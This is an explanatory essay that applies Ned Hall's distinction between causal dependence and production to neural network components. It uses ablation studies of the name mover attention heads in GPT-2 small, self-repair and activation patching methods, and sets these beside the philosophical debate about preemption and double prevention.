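# Dependence and Production: Two Kinds of Causation Applied to Neural Network Components

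## Attention heads, MLP layers and two questions about them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a score to every possible next word. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which consist of two kinds of repeated part: attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each position separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of such networks' internal workings, often ask which of these parts caused a given output. This can mean that the output would have been different without the part, or that the part carried the signal that brought the output about. The philosopher Ned Hall distinguished these two senses in 2004, with ordinary events in mind, and named them dependence and production.

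The two questions seem to have different answers in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of over 100,000 examples. The researchers traced the right name to three attention heads late in the network, 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, numbering from zero), which they called name movers. At the last word of the prompt, these heads draw mainly on the position of "Mary" and write a signal that raises the score of "Mary". When the researchers replaced the outputs of all three heads at once with averages from other sentences, the right name's lead over the wrong one shrank by only 5%, because other heads made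 up most of the loss.

Two papers repeat the test. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the lead fell by 0.28, or about 11%, from 2.57. In *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for running such experiments, the lead rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. The starting values differ, so these are not exact repeats, and the direction of the change is unsettled. But none of the three tests shows the large drop one might expect after deleting the heads that write the answer.

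On these figures, the answer hardly depended on the name movers. Showing whether they produced it requires a different kind of evidence: where the heads read, what they wrote, and whether that reached the output in the run that actually took place. Wang and colleagues do not use Hall's terms; the two questions come from applying his distinction to their results.

### Tokens, logits and the running sum

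A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This starting vector is the token's embedding. Each layer then adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and every layer reads from it and writes to it. At token position $t$, layer $l$ adds an attention output $a$ and an MLP output $m$:

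$$z_t^{l} = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^{l} + m_t^{l}$$

The attention output depends on the streams at position $t$ and all earlier positions, while the MLP output depends only on the stream at position $t$. In GPT-2 the MLP layer comes after attention, so its input is $z_t^{l-1} + a_t^{l}$. Some models, such as Pythia-1B, run the two in parallel. The order matters for causal questions because a component can be affected only by what earlier components have added. Nothing overwrites the stream, so a signal stays in it unless a later component adds its negative.

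Adding up all $L$ layers gives the final stream:

$$z_t^{L} = z_t^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left( a_t^{l} + m_t^{l} \right)$$

Each attention output is the sum of the outputs of that layer's heads. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so its final stream is the sum of the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs (leaving aside some constant terms).

The last step rescales this vector and compares it with a fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives that token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers usually work with the difference between two logits. In GPT-2 small, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. A difference of that size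 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", and reducing the difference by 5% still leaves "Mary" about 29 times as probable.

Because the final stream is a sum, a logit is a sum too. Write $C_t^i$ for the output of component $i$, $w_v$ for the fixed vector of token $v$, and $\sigma$ for the rescaling factor in that run. The component's direct contribution to the logit of $v$ is then

$$\frac{C_t^{i} \cdot w_v}{\sigma}$$

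One can read this number from a run without changing the network. It holds only for that run's $\sigma$, because removing a component also changes $\sigma$ and therefore every other contribution.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) call this quantity the direct effect and use an example to show how it can differ from the result of removing a head. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. Changes later in the network must have made up the other 0.3. They also measured such gaps for individual heads in models of several sizes and families, on ordinary text from a training set, so the puzzle of the name movers is not limited to one small model or to sentences about Mary and John.

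### Where a head reads and what it copies

An attention head does two jobs, and each has its own weights. For every position the head computes a query vector and a key vector from the residual stream. The match between the query at position $t$ and the key at position $j$ sets the attention weight $A_{t,j}$, and the weights for each $t$ sum to one. This is the attention pattern, and it decides where the head reads. What the head copies from there depends on two further matrices, the value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$:

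$$h_t = \sum_{j \le t} A_{t,j} \, W_O W_V \, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ before the head acts. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two jobs are separable. Changing the queries makes the head apply the same copying rule to a different word, while changing $W_O W_V$ makes it write something else after reading the same word.

Wang and colleagues tested the two jobs separately. For the first, they measured attention from the end of the prompt and found an average weight of 0.59 on the correct name. (*MURANO* reports 0.812, 0.742 and 0.460 for the three heads individually.) For the second, they ignored the attention pattern. They took the stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, and looked at which tokens the result favoured. For each name mover, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the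 time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The second check was needed to distinguish the name movers from two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which attend to the names in the same way but write in the opposite direction, lowering the score of the name they attend to.

An MLP layer has no attention pattern and cannot move information between positions. At each position, it computes a large set of neurons from the stream, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. "Mary" can therefore reach the end of the prompt only through a head, though MLP layers may strengthen or weaken it there. Wang and colleagues mostly did not study these layers. In early tests, they found that GPT-2 small could still do the task when any one MLP layer except the first was removed, but not when all the MLP layers after the first were removed together, so removing parts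 one at a time can mislead about MLP layers as well as heads.

### One run as a structural causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that determine each variable's value from the values of others. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Hydra Effect* how a transformer fits this definition. The prompt is the exogenous variable, whose value comes from outside the model. Every head output, MLP output, stream vector and logit is an endogenous variable, whose value follows from the equations. Running the network on a prompt solves these equations in order. Randomness is involved only afterwards, if the software samples the next token from the output probabilities. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) go further in their survey, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, and say that a model's computation graph is, by definition, its full causal graph.

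An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) call this a hard intervention, usually written $\mathrm{do}(Z = z')$. Ablation, the removal that Wang and colleagues carried out, is a hard intervention. It sets the head's output to zero, an average or a value from another prompt, and the rest of the network then runs with that value.

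A toy model from McGrath and colleagues has the structure of the name mover case. The prompt supplies a number $u$, and the equations are

$$x = u, \qquad y = x + f(x, u)$$

where $f$ is 0 if $x = u$, and $u$ otherwise. Take $u = 3$. In the unaltered run $x$ is 3, $f$ is 0 and $y$ is 3. Now set $x$ to 0. The condition for $f$ to stay at zero no longer holds, so $f$ becomes 3, and $y$ is still 3. The intervention has made no difference to $y$, even though all of $y$ came from $x$ in the unaltered run. McGrath and colleagues offer this as a model of self-repair, their term for later components making up for a loss. Under Hall's distinction, which they do not use, $x$ produced $y$ and $y$ did not depend on $x$.

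Neural networks are unusual in that anyone who has the weights can find out what would have happened if, for example, head 9.9 had written something else. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug cured a patient cannot run the same week again without the drug, and has to estimate the relevant equations from other patients. With a neural network, McGrath and colleagues write, "we know the causal model with complete certainty", down to the individual parameters, and can read every variable at once. Geiger and colleagues draw a similar contrast with the brain, noting that the main limit on observing and experimenting with an artificial network is the computation required.

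Two researchers could therefore accept every number from the original and ablated runs and still disagree about whether the name mover heads caused the answer. McGrath and colleagues leave open a similar question about whether the responsible component is the layer that has the effect in the intact network or the parts that compensate once that layer is ablated.

Knowing all the equations also does not settle how to group millions of numbers into components. McGrath and colleagues worked with whole layers and acknowledged that this was probably too coarse. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied single neurons and single directions in the weights. They argue that later components do not switch on after an ablation, and that the apparent repair is a fixed response already operating in the unaltered run.

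### Causes in one run and causes on average

From here on, the cause is a component's output on one input, such as the vector that head 9.9 adds at the last token of the Mary sentence. The effect is a logit or a difference between two logits. To ask whether the effect depended on that vector, we have to specify what would have been there instead, and zero, an average and a value from another prompt can give different answers.

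The choice of effect matters too. A logit difference covers only the two tokens it compares. GPT-2 small nearly always ranked the right name above the wrong one, but it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, with the rest spread over other tokens. A logit can also change by any amount, while an answer in the everyday sense changes only when another token overtakes the first. So the logit of "Mary" can depend to some extent on a head in a run where the answer "Mary" does not.

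Most published figures are averages over many prompts, and an average supports a different claim from a measurement on one prompt. *ObserverBench* (2026) keeps the two apart by defining the effect one prompt at a time. For prompt $i$ and a set of heads $m$, the effect of ablating the set is

$$Y_i(m) = D_i - D_i^{(m)}$$

where $D_i$ is the lead of the right name over the wrong one, in logits, in the unaltered run, and $D_i^{(m)}$ is that lead once the heads in $m$ have been ablated. If $Y_i(m)$ is 1, the right name has lost one logit of its lead on that prompt. Now suppose that $Y_i(m)$ is 2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half. The average is zero, and someone who saw only the average might conclude that the heads do nothing, when every single run depended on them.

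The amount of compensation for a real head can vary widely from one token to the next. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M, and two of the heads showed this variation while looking partly compensated on average. They also report cases in which compensation exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head. They picked the four heads by hand, so the plots show that an average can hide this much variation but not how common it is.

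The 5% figure for the name movers is an average of this kind. It is good evidence that GPT-2 small does not, in general, need those three heads to put the right name ahead. To find out whether "Mary" depended on them in a particular sentence, one has to run the ablation on that sentence. The same is true of production. The average attention weight on the correct name is 0.59, but a name mover may hardly attend to it in some runs, so showing that head 9.9 supplied "Mary" in a given run requires the attention pattern and the direct contribution from that run. Hall's distinction is about causation between single events, which philosophers call "token causation"; "token" here does not mean a piece of text.

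## Hall's distinction between dependence and production

In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall uses "cause" in a broad sense, which he calls egalitarian. If lightning starts a forest fire, the oxygen and the dry wood are also causes of the fire, even though most people would mention only the lightning. He warns against dismissing a theory of causation just because it counts an event as a cause when nobody would bother to cite it.

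Many philosophers have tried to define causation in this sense with counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. On the simplest such definition, event $c$ is a cause of event $e$ if and only if both occurred, they are wholly distinct, and $e$ would not have occurred without $c$. To work out what would have happened without $c$, Hall uses a rule from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. He supposes that the state of the world at the time of $c$ is changed just enough to remove $c$, and that the world then develops under the actual laws of nature. Everything earlier stays as it was, so we cannot infer that if $c$ had not occurred, something before it must have gone differently.

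Hall calls this relation dependence. He accepts it as one kind of causation but not the only kind, because one event sometimes helps to produce another that would have occurred anyway.

### Five theses that cannot all be true of one relation

Hall starts from five theses about causation, all of which he considers true. Below, capitalized "Dependence" refers to the thesis and lowercase "dependence" to the relation.

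| Thesis | Statement | Relation it is true of, according to Hall |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | If $c$ and $e$ are wholly distinct events and $e$ would not have occurred without $c$, then $c$ is a cause of $e$. | Dependence |
| Omissions | The failure of an event to occur can be a cause, and it can be an effect. | Dependence |
| Transitivity | Whatever causes one of the causes of $e$ is itself among the causes of $e$. | Production |
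| Locality | A series of intermediate causes, unbroken in space and time, links every cause to its effect. | Production |
| Intrinsicness | What happens within a process, together with the laws of nature, settles which of its events cause which. | Production |

The argument runs as follows:

1. Some causes make no difference to whether their effects occur, because a backup would have brought about the effect anyway. The simplest counterfactual definition therefore leaves out real causes.
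2. The best repairs to that definition rely on Transitivity, Locality or Intrinsicness.
3. In a further class of cases, which Hall calls double prevention, Dependence contradicts each of those three theses. Omissions contradicts them as well.
4. All five theses are nevertheless true of causation as people ordinarily think of it.
5. Theses that contradict one another cannot all be true of a single relation, so "causation" must cover at least two.

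Anyone who wants to keep a single causal relation has to give up at least one of the theses, as many of Hall's critics do. Whether doing so is reasonable depends on the cases.

### Production without dependence

Hall draws his cases as diagrams of neurons that fire and either trigger or block one another. The neurons are only a drawing convention and can stand for events of any kind.

In early preemption, neurons $a$ and $c$ fire at the same moment. Neuron $c$ triggers $d$, which triggers $e$. Neuron $a$ would also have triggered $e$ through $b$, but $c$ sends $b$ a blocking signal, so $b$ never fires. Clearly $c$ is a cause of $e$ and $a$ is not. Yet if $c$ had not fired, nothing would have blocked $b$, and $e$ would have fired anyway, so $e$ does not depend on $c$.

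If causation is transitive, $c$ counts as a cause of $e$ even though $e$ does not depend on $c$, because $e$ depends on $d$ and $d$ depends on $c$. The dependence of $e$ on $d$ holds because, if only $d$ had failed, $c$ would still have blocked $b$ and nothing would have triggered $e$. This relies on the ban on reasoning backwards, which stops us from inferring that if $d$ had failed, $c$ would have been absent too.

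This repair fails in late preemption, where only the effect itself stops the backup cause. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy throws a split second earlier, so her rock shatters the bottle before Billy's arrives. If her rock had vanished at any point in its flight, Billy's would have shattered the bottle instead, so the shattering does not depend on any intermediate event.

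One might reply that without Suzy the bottle would have shattered slightly later, and that a later shattering is a different event. The usual objection is that almost anything nearby would then count as a cause, including a gust of wind that nudges Suzy's rock. McDonnell, in *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, finds this objection unconvincing. If a barking dog makes the window in a similar story vibrate, slightly changing how it breaks, then on McDonnell's view the bark did contribute something, and philosophers who want the egalitarian sense of "cause" should not exclude it as irrelevant.

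Hall has a stronger answer, which he owes to the philosopher Stephen Yablo. Suppose Billy throws a Smart Rock, which has sensors, a computer, an engine, and instructions to make sure that the bottle shatters exactly when and how it in fact does. Suzy's throw is just right, so the Smart Rock does nothing. Had her rock strayed at all, the Smart Rock would have stepped in and produced an identical shattering. Counting small differences in timing does not help here, because neither Suzy's throw nor any part of her rock's flight makes any difference to the effect, yet her throw is still plainly a cause.

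That leaves two kinds of repair, one based on locality and the other on intrinsicness. Under locality, Suzy's throw is a cause because a continuous series of events connects it to the shattering, while no such series connects Billy's. Hall sketches a definition on which, roughly, $c$ is a cause of $e$ if such a series connects them and each event in it depends on the earlier ones, or would have done so if certain other events at the time of $c$ (here, Billy's throw) had not occurred. Intrinsicness gives the same result by comparing the actual case with one where Billy stays at home. Suzy's throw, the flight and the shattering are just the same in both, and with Billy at home the shattering depends on her throw. Another rock flying nearby should not change what her rock did, so her throw is a cause in the actual case too.

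### Dependence without production

In one of Hall's examples, Suzy is flying a bomber towards a target and Billy is escorting her. Billy shoots down an approaching enemy pilot, and the bombing goes ahead. If Billy had not fired, the enemy pilot would have shot Suzy down, so the bombing depends on Billy's shot. This is called double prevention because Billy prevented something that would have prevented the bombing.

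When Hall informally asked people whether Billy's shot was a cause of the bombing, their answers varied considerably. He rests his case instead on the argument that anyone who says yes because of Dependence faces problems with each of the other three theses.

The first conflict is with Locality. Billy and Enemy fight hundreds of miles from Suzy, and no physical influence passes from the fight to her plane. If the shot is a cause of the bombing, it acts across a gap in both space and time. Hall accepts that action at a distance is possible, but it would be remarkable, whereas double prevention is commonplace. Even the classical laws for elastic collisions allow one collision to prevent a second that would have prevented a third, and physicists do not regard those laws as non-local for that reason. Some defenders try to fill the gap with absences: Enemy does not approach Suzy, does not aim,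 and does not fire. Hall replies that these absences need not lie on the route Suzy actually flew. If she would have swerved under attack, Enemy would have met her somewhere else.

Hall adds a detail to the story to show the conflict with Intrinsicness. When Billy shot him down, Enemy was waiting for radio orders, which would have been to attack the nearest target, Suzy. Suppose the only difference were that his commanders intended to call him home. Enemy would then be no threat, and the bombing would not depend on Billy's shot. But Suzy's flight, Billy's shot and Enemy's crash are the same in both versions. Someone who counts the shot as a cause in the original story can save Intrinsicness only by adding the commanders' intentions to the causes of the bombing, and Hall finds that ridiculous.

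Hall uses the same example for Transitivity. If Enemy's alarm clock had not rung, Enemy would have missed his patrol and Billy would not have fired. The shot depends on the alarm and the bombing depends on the shot, so Dependence and Transitivity together make the alarm clock a cause of the bombing. In a shorter example, Billy runs to stop Suzy from breaking a window but trips over a root, and she breaks it. The breaking depends on the trip and the trip depends on the run, so Billy's attempt to stop her would be one of the causes of the breaking.

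Absences lead to the same conflicts. The bombing depends on Enemy not being in the sky near Suzy, but no continuous series of events connects that absence to her plane, and an absence has no internal character for Intrinsicness to apply to. To set Omissions against Transitivity, Hall changes the story so that Enemy's commanders ignore Suzy until Billy attacks. Outraged, they order any available fighter to go after her, but the only one in the area is the one Billy has just shot down. The shot causes Enemy's absence, and the absence allows the bombing to succeed, but Billy has only provoked a threat to the bombing and removed it in the same act.

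Hall argues that the people who call Billy's shot a cause and the people who refuse are both right, because they are talking about different relations. The bombing depended on the shot, but the shot did not help to produce it. He treats an older puzzle from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett the same way. In that puzzle, heavy rain in April keeps a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. The June fire depends on the rain, because without it there would have been no forest left to burn, but the rain did not produce the fire.

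### Hall's definition of production

Hall takes dependence to be counterfactual dependence between distinct events, so it needs little further analysis. Production needs more, and he plans to define it first for situations where no backup or other disturbance interferes, then extend the definition by comparing other situations with these. He calls this the blueprint strategy.

The basic notion is sufficiency. Let $S$ be a set of events that all occur at time $t$, and let $e$ be a later event. $S$ is sufficient for $e$ if the occurrence of $e$ follows from the laws of nature and the supposition that the events in $S$, and no others, occur at $t$. $S$ is minimally sufficient if it is sufficient and no proper subset of it is. Only genuine events can be members of these sets, so an omission can never be a producer.

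A natural first proposal is that when exactly one set of events at a given time is minimally sufficient for $e$, its members are all and only the producers of $e$ at that time. This rules out events that merely share a cause with $e$. Suppose $c$ triggers both $d$ and $b$, and $b$ triggers $e$. A theory built on regularities may mistake $d$ for a cause of $e$, because $e$ follows whenever $d$ fires. But $e$ would not have fired if $d$ alone had, so the only minimally sufficient set at that moment is $\{b\}$, and $d$ does not count as a producer.

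Hall then finds two cases in which the proposal fails. In the first, $e$ needs two signals to fire. It gets one from $c$ and one from $d$, which $a$ triggered. But if $a$ had not fired, $c$ would have supplied the second signal by a backup route. The only minimally sufficient set is therefore $\{c\}$, even though $a$ clearly helped to produce $e$. In the second, $c$ starts a chain through $d$ to $e$ and also triggers a neuron that would block $e$, but $a$ stops the blocker. The only minimally sufficient set is $\{a, c\}$, even though $a$ only removed a threat to $e$.

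What has gone wrong in both cases is that looking directly for the producers of $e$ at an early time gives a different answer from tracing them back through the steps in between. Hall therefore requires the two methods to agree. Let $t_0$ be earlier than $t_1$, and let $S_0$ and $S_1$ be the unique minimally sufficient sets for $e$ at those times. He adds two constraints. Every event $x$ in $S_1$ must itself have a unique minimally sufficient set at $t_0$, which can be written $M(x)$, and these sets together must make up $S_0$ exactly:

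$$S_0 = \bigcup_{x \in S_1} M(x)$$

In the case of the blocker, tracing $e$ back through $d$ leads only to $c$, while $S_0$ is $\{a, c\}$. The constraint fails, so the situation does not count as tidy and nothing follows yet about $a$. With this in place, the full definition has three parts:

1. Event $e$ has a pure causal history back to time $t$ if there is a unique minimally sufficient set for $e$ at every time in between and these sets meet both constraints. The history consists of the events in those sets.
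2. Event $c$ is a proximate cause of $e$ if $c$ and $e$ belong to a structure of events that matches a blueprint. A blueprint is a structure, possible under the same laws, that consists of a copy of $e$ and the pure causal history of that copy. The match concerns only what happens within the two structures, whatever their surroundings.
3. Event $c$ is a producer of $e$ if a chain of one or more proximate causes leads from $c$ to $e$.

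Intrinsicness justifies the use of blueprints, and Transitivity justifies the chaining.

Early preemption illustrates the definition. When $a$ and $c$ fire together, both $\{a\}$ and $\{c\}$ are minimally sufficient for $e$, since either neuron firing alone would have led to it. There is no unique set, so the actual situation is not tidy. If $a$ had not fired, the unique set would have been $\{c\}$ at the first moment and $\{d\}$ at the next, and tracing $d$ back would have led to $c$, as the constraints require. This is a pure causal history, and the actual situation contains a copy of every event in it, since $c$ fired, then $d$, then $e$. So $c$ is a producer. If $c$ had not fired but $a$ had, the history of $e$ would have run from $a$ through $b$. But $b$ never fired in the actual situation, so nothing there matches this blueprint, and $a$ is not a producer.

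The analysis handles late preemption in the same way, using a blueprint in which Billy does not throw. It also gives the result Hall wants for double prevention, that Billy's shot does not produce the bombing. At the time of the shot, the only minimally sufficient set for the bombing contains just Suzy's flight, because if nothing else had been happening, Enemy would not have been there to attack her. Billy's shot is not in that set, and no chain of blueprints connects it to the bombing.

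In some cases, no cause preempts the others. McDonnell discusses an example in which a firing squad of eight shoots a prisoner. Each bullet would have been deadly on its own, so the death does not depend on any single shot. Under Hall's definition, each shot can be compared with a blueprint in which only that soldier fires, so all eight shots are producers. This assumes that a death from one bullet is similar enough to a death from eight to count as a match.

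Hall admits that matching is a weak point. He cannot require perfect copies, because the gravity of Billy's rock, for example, slightly alters the path of Suzy's, but he does not say here how close a match has to be. The definition also covers only deterministic laws under which causes never act backwards in time or across a gap in time. Hall calls the definition speculative and says he is much more confident of the distinction than of this account of production. He aims only to make it plausible that production can be defined without mentioning causation, so that nobody can dismiss it as an unexplained primitive.

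The definition also explains why the two relations are so easy to confuse. If $c$ belongs to the only minimally sufficient set for $e$, then removing $c$ without replacing it removes $e$. When $c$ produces $e$ in this way, $e$ therefore also depends on $c$, unless whatever replaces $c$ leads to $e$ too. Hall has to contrive an example of this exception. Suzy throws a rock through a window, but if she had kept still, her hand would have dropped onto a switch and set off a catapult aimed at the same window.

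### The AND gate

Some events that seem to be producers turn out not to be on closer inspection. Hall describes a box with two inputs, $c$ and $d$, that fires if and only if both inputs fire. When the box fires, it triggers $e$. Here $c$ and $d$ appear to jointly produce $e$ in the ordinary way.

The box contains smaller neurons, and the last of them sends the signal to $e$. The signal from $d$ stops something inside the box that would have kept this last neuron from firing, but it does not help to trigger the neuron. At this scale, $d$ does what Billy did for Suzy.

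Hall considers two rules for deciding the case. A lenient rule would count $d$ as a producer of $e$ because $d$ helped produce the firing of the box, which produced $e$. A strict rule would not count $d$, because it requires a producer to have helped produce every event in between, and $d$ did not help produce the firing of the last small neuron. Hall concludes that either answer can be correct, depending on the level of description. $d$ is a producer of $e$ if the account mentions only the box, but not if it mentions the small neurons.

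This is a considerable concession, because two people can know everything about the device and disagree about whether $d$ produced $e$ without either being mistaken. Dependence does not vary with how one describes the inside of the box, since without $d$ neither the box nor $e$ would have fired. Hall leaves open exactly what a level of description is and how the context of a conversation selects one.

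### One concept or two

De Vreese and Weber (2008), in *Confusion and Bad Arguments in the Conceptual Analysis of Causation*, examine how Hall and two of his opponents, Phil Dowe and James Woodward, argue. They consider Hall's method sound, though they stress that this does not make his conclusion true. Hall sets out to describe how people ordinarily use the word "cause", respects their judgements about cases, and reports the cases that his theory cannot handle. De Vreese and Weber do find faulty arguments in Dowe and Woodward, who defend a single concept of causation.

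Dowe holds, roughly, that only production is causation. He counts omissions and preventions as "quasi-causation" at best, and applies that label even to drowning someone by holding her head under water, because this kills by keeping oxygen out. De Vreese and Weber object that he uses ordinary judgements as evidence against rival theories but sets them aside when they count against his own. They think he needs a reason for revising these particular judgements and does not give one.

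In the dissertation *Production, not Dependence*, Yuval Abrams takes the same side, but accepts that dependence matters in the theory of explanation and of legal responsibility. Suppose someone had a duty to act but failed to, and another person suffered harm. On Abrams's account, the first person is liable without having caused the harm. The liability comes from their duty to put the other person in a better position than the one they ended up in.

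Hall anticipates this objection and agrees that production seems the more central notion, since nobody hesitates to call Suzy's rock a cause, while many people hesitate to say the same of Billy's shot. But he thinks it goes too far to deny that dependence is causal at all, partly because it plays the role of causation in explanation and decision, and partly because he sees no other way to count omissions as causes. The second reason will not persuade Abrams, who denies that omissions are causes. The two sides agree about which relation is present in each of the main cases, but still disagree about whether both relations are kinds of causation.

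Woodward, by contrast, analyses causes as things one could manipulate to change their effects, and he sees no reason to put Billy's shot in a separate category. His example comes from the bacterium *E. coli*, which makes the enzymes that digest lactose only when lactose is present. Allolactose, a molecule formed from lactose, binds to a protein that would otherwise keep the genes for these enzymes switched off. This is double prevention, yet biologists readily call allolactose a cause. De Vreese and Weber reply that the same biologists call this mechanism "negative control" and distinguish it from "positive control", in which a molecule switches the genes on directly. The example therefore also gives Hall some support, because scientists found it useful to distinguish the two mechanisms even though a single word covers both.

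Other philosophers try to keep the distinction without splitting causation in two. In the lecture *Causal Reality*, Strevens proposes that there is a single kind of causal "stuff" and two levels of talk about it, one more concrete and the other more abstract. His earlier paper *Causality Reunified* (2013) compares facts about what made a difference to facts about an object's centre of mass. The latter summarise how mass is distributed through the object, and the former summarise a network of more basic causal influences. If this is right, production and dependence are not rivals, but the concrete level is more fundamental. Glynn (2013), in *Causal Foundationalism, Physical Causation, and Difference-Making*, resists this ranking, arguing that there is at least some initial reason to count facts about difference-making among the fundamental causal facts.

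There is also linguistic evidence against the claim that "cause" has two meanings. When a word has two separate meanings, using it once for both sounds like a joke, as in "she lost her keys and her temper". *Is "Cause" Ambiguous?* (Corkum, 2022) argues that "cause" does not behave like this and is therefore not ambiguous. This is less damaging to the weaker claim that there are two kinds of causation, with which Hall says he would be content. He compares the word "mother", which can apply to the woman who supplied the egg, the woman who gave birth or the woman who raised the child, and says he does not know whether these are three concepts or three ways of falling under one. He cares that production and dependence have different criteria and need different analyses.

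Psychology experiments do not settle the matter either. Some philosophers have cited evidence that people perceive causation by one mental process and infer it by another, which might correspond to two concepts. Dinh and Danks (2022), in *Causal Pluralism in Philosophy*, argue that the apparent split comes from differences in experimental methods. Henne, in the talk *One Concept of Causation*, goes further and holds that recent work on causal judgement favours a single, counterfactual concept. This evidence is about how people think about causes, so it would not show that Suzy's rock and Billy's shot stand in the same relation to their effects.

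It would be more awkward for Hall if there were two concepts but he had drawn the line between them in the wrong place. McDonnell distinguishes contributing at all to an effect from making the particular difference that people care about in a given context. Each member of the firing squad contributed to the prisoner's death, but none made the difference between his living and dying. This verdict resembles Hall's, but McDonnell's line depends on people's interests, whereas Hall intends both of his relations to be egalitarian. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, uses causal models for causation between types of event and physical processes for causation between particular events, whereas Hall's two relations would both hold between particular events. Andreas and Günther (2022) claim that a single formal definition can handle preemption, overdetermination and double prevention.

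Hall concedes that his argument does not settle how to divide the theses between the two kinds of causation. He has shown that Dependence and Omissions both conflict with Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness, but it does not follow that Dependence and Omissions describe the same relation, or that the other three theses belong together. He has a strong hunch that omissions cause things only by way of dependence. Otherwise, he keeps the two groups as a working hypothesis because he has found no conflict within either. He admits that ordinary causal talk may be messier than this division.

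One of Hall's own examples suggests that it is. In it, Suzy has a second escort who would have shot Enemy down if Billy had not. The bombing no longer depends on Billy's shot, and the shot still did not help to produce it. Yet many people who gave Billy some credit in the original case will still want to, since the second escort did nothing. If an invulnerable shield around Suzy's plane replaces the second escort, that inclination mostly disappears, although the bombing would again have succeeded without Billy. Hall suggests that in the escort case people hold fixed the fact that the second escort never fired, and ask what would have happened without Billy's shot. With the shield, it is hard to see what they could hold fixed in the same way. Hall is not at all sure that this explanation works, and he lists the case among the problems still to be resolved for the dependence half of his account.

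## Testing dependence by ablation

Ablation tests dependence by the same rule Hall uses for events. It keeps everything before the chosen component as it was, changes the component's output, and computes what follows with the same weights.

Let $Y(x)$ be the output of interest on prompt $x$, such as the lead of "Mary" over "John" in logits. Let $Y(x;\, C = c')$ be that lead after a researcher sets the output of component $C$ to $c'$ and all later components respond. The total effect of $C$ is the difference:

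$$\mathrm{TE}(C) = Y(x) - Y(x;\, C = c')$$

If the total effect is not zero, the lead depended on what $C$ wrote. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls the total effect the "indirect effect" because he treats the component as a step between the prompt and the output. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call it the "natural indirect effect" and reserve "total effect" for the result of exchanging the whole prompt.

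An ablation of name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small goes as follows:

1. Run the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and record the lead of "Mary" over "John".
2. Run it on a second prompt with three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice, and save what head 9.9 writes there.
3. Run the first prompt again, but overwrite the output of head 9.9 with the saved values.
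4. Let the MLP layer of layer 9 and everything in layers 10 and 11 compute their outputs from the changed stream.
5. Record the new lead and subtract it from the old one.

Because of step 4, this procedure measures a total effect. Holding the other components at their original values would measure a direct effect instead. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the procedure on 1,000 pairs of prompts, the average total effect of head 9.9 was 0.294 logits, which is small compared with the lead of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured on similar sentences.

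### What to put in the component's place

Removing a rock from the air is a fairly definite change, but an attention head always writes some vector. Ablating the head therefore means replacing its output with another value, and each replacement value tests a different counterfactual.

| Replacement | What would the output have been if the component had written... |
|---|---|
| Zero | nothing at all? |
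| Mean | its average output, with nothing specific to this prompt? |
| Value from another prompt | what it writes on that other prompt? |
| Optimised constant | the one fixed vector that does the least damage across many prompts? |

Suppose a head writes a single number $h$, and the right name's lead is $h - 3$. On this prompt $h$ is 5, so the lead is 2. The average of $h$ over all prompts is 4, and on one other prompt $h$ is 7. Replacing $h$ with zero lowers the lead to −3, a total effect of 5, and the wrong name wins. Replacing it with the mean lowers the lead only to 1, and the right name still wins. Replacing it with the value from the other prompt raises the lead to 4, a total effect of −2. The answer "Mary" therefore depends on this head when the replacement is zero, but not when it is the mean. These two claims are compatible because each specifies a different replacement.

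*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains why zero and mean ablation differ by splitting a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Mean ablation also has problems. Mueller repeats an example in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their mean is the centre, a value the pair never takes on any input. And if a component writes the same vector on every prompt, mean ablation leaves its output unchanged, even if that vector is essential.

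A researcher who replaces a component's value with one from another prompt can choose which information to change. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. If the replacement values come from "The Louvre is in", the test identifies components that handle the landmark. If they come from an Italian version of the sentence, it identifies components that handle the language.

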